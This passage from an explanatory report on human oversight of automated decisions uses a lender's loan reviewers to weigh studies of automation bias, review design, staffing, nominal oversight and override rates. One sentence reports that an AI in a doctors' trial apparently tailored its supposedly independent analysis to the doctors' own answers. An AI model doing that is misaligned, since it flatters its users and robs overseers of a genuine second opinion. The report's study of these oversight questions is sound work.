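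The researchers then asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had advice from a fair system and 477 from a generic one. Those who received advice followed it equally often whether it was fair or discriminatory, and their oversight did not prevent the generic systems from discriminating. The fair systems reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias, because participants still acted on their own preferences.

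The researchers warned participants who had a generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. But they also paid participants according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, and in the researchers' own checks the generic systems were about 92% accurate, compared with 85% for the fair ones. Some participants may have recognised the discrimination and followed the advice anyway to earn more. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override.

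If so, better detection alone would not have solved the problem. A lender that rewards employees only for loans repaid gives them a reason to accept a discriminatory recommendation when it predicts repayment well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations have to address bias in the system and in its users together, rather than rely on individual overseers.

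*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) studied racial bias in hiring in the United States. It analysed 1,526 shortlists made by 528 people, who had four minutes per job to choose three of five candidates. Four candidates were equally qualified, two white men and two men of another race, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Each participant made one shortlist without AI and three with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

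For high-status jobs, the probability that a participant chose more white than non-white candidates was 49% without AI, 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. Participants matched the AI even more closely when its bias was moderate, favouring white candidates 75% of the time when 74% of its recommendations did. In some conditions, the recommendations still influenced participants who considered them poor or unimportant.

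The four main candidates were equally qualified, so participants could follow the AI without choosing anyone less suitable. People might resist the advice more if it favoured a weaker candidate, but close decisions are common in hiring. No single shortlist in the experiment was an error, so a catch rate would be meaningless. The discrimination appears only in the totals across shortlists, which an individual recruiter may never see.

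### When doctors receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

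Doctors who saw unaltered recommendations scored about 85% on diagnostic accuracy, and those whose recommendations included planted errors scored about 73%. Only half of the second group's cases contained these errors, so accuracy on those cases probably fell by about twice the 12-point gap between the groups. The trial was small and used written cases, but its participants were qualified doctors who had recently learned that such systems make mistakes.

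An earlier experiment suggests that experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but that even experienced reviewers miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% and 46% of the time.

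### When a person and a system do better together

Bad advice from an AI system can lower a person's accuracy even if the system helps her on average. To decide whether to employ reviewers at all, the lender needs to compare how well the reviewers and the system perform together against how well each performs alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

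Combinations of people and AI tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse than the better of the two alone in tasks where people made decisions, and significantly better in tasks where they created something, such as a text. Reviewing loan recommendations is a decision task, so the overall result gives the lender little reason to expect that adding a reviewer will help.

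This pattern arises partly because a reviewer choosing between approval and refusal improves on the system only if more than half of her overrides are right. At the assumed rates, 75% of her overrides are right among the lender's marked files, but only 24% would be right among the unmarked ones. As a system improves, it makes fewer errors, so even if a reviewer's H and F stay the same, a growing share of her overrides change correct outputs, and she can end up introducing more errors than she corrects.

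Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" to mean that a reviewer and a system together do better than either would alone. With the reviewer's help, the lender gets 88% of the marked cases right, compared with 80% for the system alone. If the reviewer would get 82% right without seeing the system's recommendations, the combination achieves synergy. If she would get 92% right, the lender would do better to hide the recommendations from her. The lender can find out how accurate she is on her own only by having her decide some files without them.

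The reviewer and the system also need to make different mistakes. A reviewer who uses the same data as the system and reasons in the same way will mostly agree with its errors. She is more useful if she can get information the system lacks and recognise which cases need it.

The later experiments described here mostly measure how far people follow advice, so they do not update the pooled estimate. Anthropic's test of permission requests points in the same direction for one task, because the testers' refusals would have added almost nothing to what the automated monitor caught. The experiments in the meta-analysis end in mid-2023, and AI systems have improved considerably since then, so they are probably better than people at more tasks now. Reviewers may still be useful for any particular task, because a system that is better on average can still fail badly on an identifiable group of cases.

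### Whether laboratory results carry over

These experiments may understate how well reviewers catch errors in practice. Beck and colleagues' participants had never done the task before and had nothing to lose if they missed an error. A loan officer, by contrast, knows the credit rules, may have to answer for a mistake and can phone the applicant. In several experiments, the researchers also invented the advice, so its errors may not resemble those of a real system.

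The studies of professionals weaken this objection but do not remove it. Hiring and banking staff followed discriminatory advice as often as fair advice, and experienced radiologists accepted many wrong suggestions. However, the hiring and banking staff were paid a few euros to choose among applicants and were not doing so for their employers, and the radiologists were not treating patients. The small bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment made no difference, but this is weak evidence of what people do when they could lose their job over a bad decision.

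Laboratory conditions can also make reviewers look better than they are. More than half of the scored figures in the emissions task were wrong, and about half of the advice to the cadets was too. But the lender's system is wrong in only 6% of cases. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who meets one error in every 40 files may therefore be less alert than the experiments suggest.

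The experiments were also short. Participants checked ten figures, compared 12 pairs of applicants or drew up four shortlists. An employee who reviews files all day may get tired or learn that the system is usually right. But she can also learn its characteristic mistakes, which nobody can do in 12 minutes with invented advice.

The question is hard to settle with better data because organisations rarely let researchers observe their decisions. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author of the American hiring study, said in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* that real hiring data is "almost impossible" to get because it is sensitive and raises privacy concerns. Even with access, researchers would often not know which decisions were wrong. In an experiment they know the right answers, but the conditions are less realistic.

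The experiments are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it will. They give good reason to expect people to miss errors that take specialist knowledge to spot, and to absorb a bias they cannot see in individual cases. They do not justify assuming the same catch rate in other work. A lender that assumed the 82% rate from the emissions task would be far too confident that its reviewers would catch errors in applying its rules, and one that assumed 31% might dismiss employees who catch most errors in the documents they know well.

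### Where reviewers add value

Reviewers also did well in parts of the same studies. In the emissions task, only 43% of the scored figures were correct before review, but participants judged about two-thirds of these figures correctly. The "AI" was unusually bad, which left plenty of errors to catch, but untrained people still found most of the errors they could check directly against a table. The cadets rarely switched from a correct answer to a wrong one when they could see the features that mattered.

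De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied real decisions at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some calls. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. They had information from the call and the family's records, so they could form a judgement without relying on the score.

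## Setting up the reviewer's work

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective only if she has the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant facts (which the hotline staff in Pennsylvania had), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Each of these depends partly on her employer, and a conscientious employee cannot make up for everything the employer fails to provide.

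### What the lender has to supply

A reviewer has power over the outcome if she can do something that would avert the harm. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or an intervention that the workplace ignores. The lender therefore has to let her overrides take effect without a manager's permission. Lacking power may also affect how people see the work. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

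Access to the facts means that the reviewer knows enough to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. To review a loan file, for example, the reviewer needs the applicant's documents, the credit rules, a list of the system's usual mistakes and a way to ask the applicant questions.

Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can destroy it, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The lender can protect it with sensible hours and varied work.

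A reviewer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due. Someone who recognises a discriminatory refusal but lets it pass to meet a target does not meet this condition. The lender influences intentions through pay, targets and its choice of reviewers. (The competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires do little about a sales bonus.)

Sterz and colleagues argue that power, access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. If the lender gives an employee thirty seconds per file and no authority to refuse, it cannot fairly blame her for the errors she lets through. Sterz and colleagues do not test their account experimentally or say how much of each condition is enough.

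### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

A reviewer who sees the recommendation first may look mainly for facts that support it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to prevent this. They showed 199 people in the United States pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, wrong for a quarter of the meals, offered suggestions with explanations. Instead of seeing the suggestion at once, as in the ordinary designs, participants using the three designs had to make a decision they could later revise, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before it appeared.

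| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Made to think first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the suggestion was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three designs that made people think first did not differ measurably from one another. On average, they raised the share of wrong suggestions that people rejected from 36% to 52%, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals for which the AI's suggestions were wrong.

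Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point, although a gain of 19 points on a quarter of the meals would by itself have added almost 5. Participants must therefore have done worse, by roughly 5 points, when the suggestion was right. If the lender's reviewers changed in the same way, with H up 16 points and F up 5, they would catch 64 more errors in the marked files but create 80 more, so the design would leave 16 more errors overall. This is a rough inference from averages.

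Participants rated the designs that made them think first as more complex and liked them slightly less, at 3.62 out of 5 compared with 3.78, though that difference could be chance. In general, the more people liked a design, the worse they did when the suggestion was wrong. A lender that chose its review screen by a satisfaction survey could therefore choose badly.

Later tests with professionals also found little or no gain in accuracy. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded their findings before seeing the AI's answers agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds afterwards. They also found the AI less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The AI was more accurate than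 the radiologists, so those who saw its answers from the start did marginally better, but the order made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US doctors to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either from the start of a case or after writing their own answers. Doctors scored 85% when they consulted the AI first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. The score with only conventional resources was 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who consulted the AI first scored about 9 points higher than those who answered first. The AI alone did at least as well as either group, and the researchers did not plant errors in its advice, so the trial provides little evidence about how well doctors catch bad advice.

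Everett and colleagues also noticed signs that the AI adapted its supposedly independent analysis to the doctor's answers. To avoid this, the lender's system should store its recommendation before the reviewer enters her own decision.

People who decide before seeing advice seem to follow it less, whether it is good or bad. Having reviewers decide first on marked files is still useful to the lender, because it measures their unaided accuracy and gives them practice at deciding. The lender can have a colleague read the disputed files to limit any false overrides this causes.

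### Explanations the reviewer can check

An explanation helps a reviewer catch an error only if she examines it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) reports evidence of this: explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

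Explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI when they make an answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow. They made little difference when people could check the answer just as easily without them.

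For the lender, "monthly income 2,400 euros, payslip, page 3" is a useful explanation because the reviewer can check it by opening page 3. She can't check "Income contributed 40% to this refusal" against anything in the file. Even the useful explanation directs her to information the system used, so she could still miss a document it did not use.

The effect of an explanation also depends on how people use it. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved predictions of diabetes. The lender could ask reviewers "Which document would change your decision?" before showing the explanation. A chat with the system is riskier, because the system can answer a reviewer's objections even when it is wrong. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), studies have found that dialogue can lead to more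 appropriate reliance than a fixed explanation, but also to over-reliance when the AI is wrong.

### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

It would be easier to tell reviewers that the system makes mistakes, or that they are responsible for the decision. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested both instructions with 93 people, mostly psychology students. For each of two posts, participants chose five of ten applicants with the help of a dashboard that rated them. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise her academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

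One group read a warning that similar systems had made errors and an instruction to check all relevant information. In the first task, they opened about 15 of the most detailed pages on average, compared with 8 in the control group, but they did not choose significantly better applicants. They still rated their own decisions more highly than the control group did, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.7.

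Another group read that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to explain it. They reported feeling more responsible, but they didn't check more or make better choices than the control group.

The experiment could have missed a modest benefit because each group had only about 30 people and the control group already chose more than four of the five right applicants on average. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier work by Skitka and colleagues in which people who were responsible for their overall performance checked more and decided better. Making people responsible for the quality of the result may therefore work, but a legal notice at the top of the screen does this only weakly.

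Accountability can also discourage overrides. Reports take extra work, and Sterz and colleagues point out that a reviewer who has to file one may approve a recommendation she doubts because she cannot easily explain her doubt. The lender can avoid this by asking for one sentence of reasons for every decision, including approvals.

Giving reviewers practice with real errors seems more promising than warning them that errors occur. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who saw system errors in training became better at identifying them later. But training doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors, as the Pakistan trial of doctors trained to use AI showed.

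### Time, breaks and rotation

In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, participants who spent longer on the detailed pages chose better applicants, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43. This does not prove that extra time helps, because more careful people may also take longer. But nobody could have found the errors without opening those pages, so reviewers can't find such errors if their quota leaves no time to open them.

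In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they focused on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses, and they wanted to know exactly what their job was. The lender already directs its reviewers to marked files, but it should also tell them which errors matter most.

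Deciding first may take longer. Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in time, while the doctors in Everett and colleagues' study took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding participants who had not followed instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds, or 15%. A 15% increase would raise the lender's 500 hours of marked reviews to about 575.

Research on vigilance has long supported breaks. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited studies showing that after about half an hour, even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. That limit may not apply to reading loan files, which is more varied work, but the radiologists whose performance fell during the morning were doing varied work too.

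Mitchell and colleagues recommend compulsory breaks and rotation between tasks, or between working with and without AI, but they did not test these measures. The lender could start with blocks of 90 minutes, about five files each, and compare catch rates early and late in the day. Rotation can move people away before they have learned the system's typical mistakes, so it makes more sense to vary the work within a day than to replace the team every month.

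### A second reviewer who has not seen the first decision

A second reviewer who knows the first reviewer's decision may defer to it, just as the first reviewer may defer to the system. The lender can show the second reviewer only the file and ask for her own decision. If she receives only overrides, she may guess that the first reviewer disagreed with the system, but she will not know whether the first reviewer approved or refused the loan.

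The table applies the assumed rates (H = 60%, F = 5%) to the 2,000 marked files, on the optimistic assumption that reviewers make their mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Reviews | Errors caught | Errors created | Errors remaining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One reviewer | 2,000 | 240 | 80 | 240 |
| A colleague reads each override, and both must agree | 2,320 | 144 | 4 | 260 |
| A colleague reads each override, and a third person settles disagreements | 2,492 | 202 | 8 | 206 |
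| Two people read every file, and a third settles disagreements | 4,344 | 259 | 12 | 153 |

Requiring two people to agree on every override makes things worse, because it cancels 96 correct overrides and only 76 false ones. Adding a third person to settle disagreements prevents 34 more errors than a single reviewer does. This saves 17,000 euros and requires about 4,900 euros of extra reviews. Having two people read everything saves still more, but it more than doubles the work.

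In practice, the gains will be smaller because reviewers often make the same mistakes. If everyone misunderstands the rule on bonuses, a second and third reviewer will repeat the error. Reviewers with different backgrounds may help, and so may a colleague who phones the applicant instead of rereading the same documents.

If a third person settles disputed overrides and each marked review gets 15% more time, the lender needs about 715 hours a month. The random sample of unmarked files takes another 100 hours. Eight employees have 960 hours, so they would work at 85% of capacity.

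### Keeping reviewers apart from those who gain by approval

Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both prevent unfair hiring and invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if correcting unfairness means inviting someone who looks less suitable on paper. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should oversee it, and that employers drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. The pay in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment gave professionals a similar reason to accept discriminatory advice.

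A salesperson on commission gains when the lender approves a loan. The manager who bought the system gains when reviewers accept its recommendations, including its refusals, because frequent overrides make the purchase look bad. Neither should review files or set reviewers' pay. Unlike the salesperson, an employee who answers only for unpaid loans has a reason to refuse any doubtful applicant.

Separating the roles can deprive the reviewer of knowledge, because the salesperson may know the applicant's circumstances better than anyone. The reviewer should be able to question her without having to accept her view. In a firm too small for separate roles, someone from another department could read a sample of the decisions.

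### When reviewers lose the skill they need

Bainbridge's central irony is that automation takes away practice at the task a person must perform when automation fails. The operator of an automatic plant mostly watches, so she loses manual skill and her feel for the process. But when she has to take over, conditions are usually abnormal, so she needs more skill than before. A loan reviewer who reads recommendations for years could likewise forget how to assess an applicant without one.

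Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) reported field evidence from medicine in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths in the bowel. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

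This was an observational comparison, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate without it. The patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier, since there were 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period and 795 in the earlier one. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts. The result is a reason to test for loss of skill elsewhere, but not an estimate of how much skill a loan reviewer would lose.

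Mitchell and colleagues argue against the view that such problems will fade as users adapt to AI, as they did to search engines. They say a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an AI agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. Their evidence that skills are already declining includes users' own accounts and a study of brain activity during essay writing, but neither measures how well people review.

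The objection has some force, because people can safely lose skills they no longer need, such as long division for accountants. But a reviewer's job is to recognise when the system is wrong, so the lender cannot let her lose that ability while relying on her to catch errors. If the system became so reliable that her judgement added nothing, the lender should reconsider the role rather than keep an unskilled person in it.

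Regular work without AI is the obvious remedy, though how much a reviewer needs is unknown. Two employees already check each of the 200 unmarked files every month, so the lender can provide this practice at no extra cost by never showing them the system's recommendation. Each of the eight reviewers would then decide 50 cases a month unaided, and someone else could compare their decisions with the system's.

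### A role description for the lender's reviewers

| Item | Loan recommendation reviewer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find and correct wrong recommendations before they reach applicants. |
| Daily work | About 18 files: 12 or 13 marked files, 3 disputed files from colleagues and 2 or 3 from the random sample. |
| Procedure for marked files | Read the file and record your decision. Then open the recommendation and its explanation, and confirm or change your decision. Give one sentence of reasons, whether you approve or override. |
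| Disputed and sample files | Decide from the file alone. You will not see the recommendation or a colleague's decision. |
| Authority | You may override any recommendation. Your override stands unless two colleagues who have not seen your decision both disagree. No manager may reverse it. |
| Information | You have all the applicant's documents, the credit rules and a current list of the system's known errors. You may phone the applicant. |
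| Time | Allow about 17 minutes for a marked file, as an average and not a limit. If the queue grows, the manager adds staff or tells applicants about the delay. |
| Breaks | Stop for 15 minutes after every 90 minutes of review. Tell the team leader if you are too tired to continue, and she will give you other work. |
| Training | Before starting, decide 50 past files, including some that the system got wrong, and discuss your mistakes. Repeat this after each major change to the system. |
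| Independence | You report to the head of credit quality, not to sales or the system's project manager. Do not review applications from relatives, friends or your own former customers. |
| Pay | Fixed salary, with no bonus for files completed, loans approved or recommendations accepted. |
| Tests | Some files contain seeded errors. A missed one can lead to a break or more training, but not to lower pay. |
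| Raising the alarm | If you see the same fault three times in a week, tell the system's supervisor that day. She can pause the system. |

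## Telling effective oversight from nominal oversight

Clerks in Poland's job centres had the same authority as the lender's reviewers. They could reject any result from the program that sorted unemployed people into groups, and they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. People can leave authority granted in writing unused, or use it often and badly, so a count of overrides is not enough to show whether oversight works. To find out, the lender has to test its reviewers on cases with known answers.

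### When the program decides in practice

The Polish government introduced the program in 2014 to ration help in almost 350 job centres. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the program used 24 pieces of data, including age, gender, disability and interview answers, to place each person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About 30% of the unemployed fell into the third profile, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little.

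Officially, the program only advised the clerks, but most of them lacked the time to consider its results in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The override rate comes from early statistics, and practice varied between offices. In many, the program's result was effectively final, while in others staff treated it as one part of a wider assessment.

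The program seems unlikely to have been right 99% of the time, so a 1% override rate is not reassuring. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data on unemployed people were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions. Poland's Supreme Audit Office concluded that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. If 10% of the profiles were wrong, clerks who overrode 1% of the results would have caught at most a tenth of the errors.

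The unemployed could not challenge the result or demand that a person reconsider it. The Polish Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because parliament had not specified in law which data the program could use. The government then decided to abolish the scheme by December 2019.

Police officers have also overtrusted a system they were supposed to check. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a study of live facial recognition in London. Officers there were not required to follow the system, but they judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. At least two in three of the matches they accepted were therefore wrong.

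In Detroit, police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The city's police chief has admitted that the system is wrong 96% of the time. No ordinary reviewer could make such a system safe. Even an officer who rejected 90% of the wrong matches and only 5% of the right ones would accept about ten wrong matches for every four right ones.

### Why organisations keep nominal oversight

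Nominal oversight can be cheaper for the organisation that runs it. If the lender's reviewers spent one minute on each marked file instead of 15, the work would cost about 1,300 euros a month instead of 20,000. Real review prevents 160 errors that would cost 500 euros each, or 80,000 euros in total, but applicants would bear much of that loss. If the lender bore less than about 23% of it, the lender would save money by having its employees click "approve" without real review.

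The law can add to this incentive. Green argues that rules on "solely" automated decisions, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, encourage organisations to add a superficial human step. Wilson and colleagues make a similar point about the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive. It excluded systems in which a person played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that one did. (The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.)

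A human reviewer also helps an organisation answer its critics. Green reports that Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for being objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when the public objected. In Poland, officials presented profiling as technical and scientific. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that this hid a change in people's social rights and helped justify keeping the rules secret.

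Nominal oversight can also arise unintentionally. The Polish labour ministry wanted clerks to have the final say, but it also wanted job centres to decide more uniformly. Every override made decisions less uniform, so a clerk could not serve both aims.

### Green's objection to oversight requirements

Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. None requires anyone to test, before an algorithm comes into use, whether people can oversee it.

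Green argues that people cannot reliably do what the policies require, relying largely on experiments like those described earlier. He also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed tools acceptable. A public that would reject an algorithm acting alone may accept it once a human has the final say. If that human cannot correct the algorithm, the public is falsely reassured and misses a chance to stop its use.

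Green's main example is a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, in sentencing. The court knew the program's faults, so it required that judges keep their discretion and receive a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory. If the score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change sentences, the court needed evidence that it changes them for the better.

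Green adds that even perfect oversight would not justify some tools. Testing reviewers cannot settle that kind of objection. If police surveillance of a neighbourhood is unjust, an officer who corrects every false match does not make it any less so.

Green would replace these policies with "institutional oversight". A government agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm. Some uses would be prohibited. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could mostly decide matters that follow fixed rules. If the algorithm was untrustworthy, people alone would decide matters that call for discretion. In the remaining cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only if experiments showed that it improved their decisions.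 Those experiments would start with laypeople, who are quicker to recruit, and continue with the professionals who would use the system.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green bases this step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments can use surveillance technology only after a public meeting and approval by the City Council. The lender doesn't need a council's approval, but it could still write the justification and run the experiments before it launches a system.

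### When the nearest person takes the blame

After the Detroit arrest became public, all three companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the police officers who had used it. The police chief also blamed the officers, citing "sloppy" investigative work. The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Green thinks the chief and the companies were more responsible than the officers, because they chose to deploy an unreliable system.

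*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred from misleading readings that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made mistakes, but the plant's designers had decided what the control room would show, and its managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the part whose blockage started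 the accident.

Rules can determine who gets blamed before anything goes wrong. Under the certification standards Elish describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The standards don't account for how bad people are at taking over suddenly. By those standards, the autopilot had not malfunctioned when Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, so only the pilots were left to blame. Similarly, if a lender names the reviewer as the safeguard against wrong decisions, every error that reaches an applicant counts as the reviewer's failure, even if the lender gave her one minute to find it.

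The person closest to an accident does not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had already traced the accidents to the manufacturer by the time the public heard of them. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones, in which a human operator takes the blame for a system's failure, mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. She studies public blame, not legal liability, and a handful of famous accidents cannot show how often the wrong person is blamed.

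### Why require oversight anyway

Walter's *Human Oversight Done Right* (2023) defends oversight with the example of a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff overruled many wrong scores. Whether oversight works depends on the task, the system and the people, so failures elsewhere do not justify giving it up. Walter counts Green among those who would abandon oversight altogether, but Green explicitly rejects letting algorithms run alone. They disagree about whether requiring human oversight is itself harmful.

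The Polish case suggests a stronger reply to Green, which is that institutions can act too slowly to help people who are wrongly classified. Institutions did end that scheme, much as he would want. Auditors criticised it, the human rights commissioner took it to the Constitutional Tribunal, and a campaign group won the release of the scoring rules. But this took about five years. A single mother whom the program had wrongly placed in the third profile needed help that week, and only the clerk in front of her could have provided it.

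Green could answer that his procedure would have stopped the program before it started. That may be true of faults that a review finds in advance, but the procedure does not help with a fault that appears later, for instance after a software update. Someone must still be able to reverse decisions and halt the system then. Green's evidence also concerns people who judge single cases, so we can infer little from it about a supervisor who watches totals and can halt the whole system.

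His warning about false security still applies, but the requirement can be kept while avoiding much of that harm. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a method for validating AI agents in drug development. It requires a company to assess a system's risk before taking any human review into account, and then to validate the review as part of the workflow. Most of them work in the industry, and they have not yet shown that different assessors would reach the same results. But the order of the steps makes sense for the lender too, which would have to show that its human checks work before relying on them to call a system safe.

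### What an override rate can show

Organisations often point to overrides as evidence of real oversight. Guidance from European data protection authorities encourages this by warning that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the system too often. The table shows why the number of overrides proves little. It compares two teams that each override 320 of the lender's 2,000 marked recommendations with a third that overrides none.

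| Team | Overrides | Errors caught | Errors created | Errors remaining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The lender's reviewers | 320 | 240 | 80 | 240 |
| Picks files at random | 320 | 64 | 256 | 592 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |

The first two teams have the same override rate of 16%, so a manager who looked only at override rates could not tell the team that picks at random from the lender's reviewers. Yet the team that picks at random leaves more errors than the team that does nothing.

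Frequent overrides can do harm. American judges often override algorithms that recommend releasing defendants before trial, and Green cites evidence that they detain more people as a result and treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Walter cites a study by Stevenson and Doleac which found that if judges had followed the algorithm, they could have jailed considerably fewer people without reducing public safety. Not every override is a mistake, because a judge may have reasons that the risk score leaves out. But a court that reported a high override rate as proof of careful oversight would be hiding these harms. Green recommends checking overrides for racial disparities, and the lender could also compare overrides by applicants' sex or nationality where the law allows it to use such data.

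An override rate does set an upper limit on the catch rate. If *r* is the share of recommendations that reviewers override and *p* the share that are wrong, then

*r* = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*.

Since *F* cannot be negative, *H* can be no higher than *r*/*p*. For the lender's marked files, the limit is 16% divided by 20%, or 80%. If the override rate fell to 2%, reviewers could catch at most 10% of the errors, and the lender would know something was wrong without running a test. The lender can therefore learn something from a very low override rate if it knows roughly how often the system errs, but it can learn almost nothing from a normal or high rate.

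### Seeded errors

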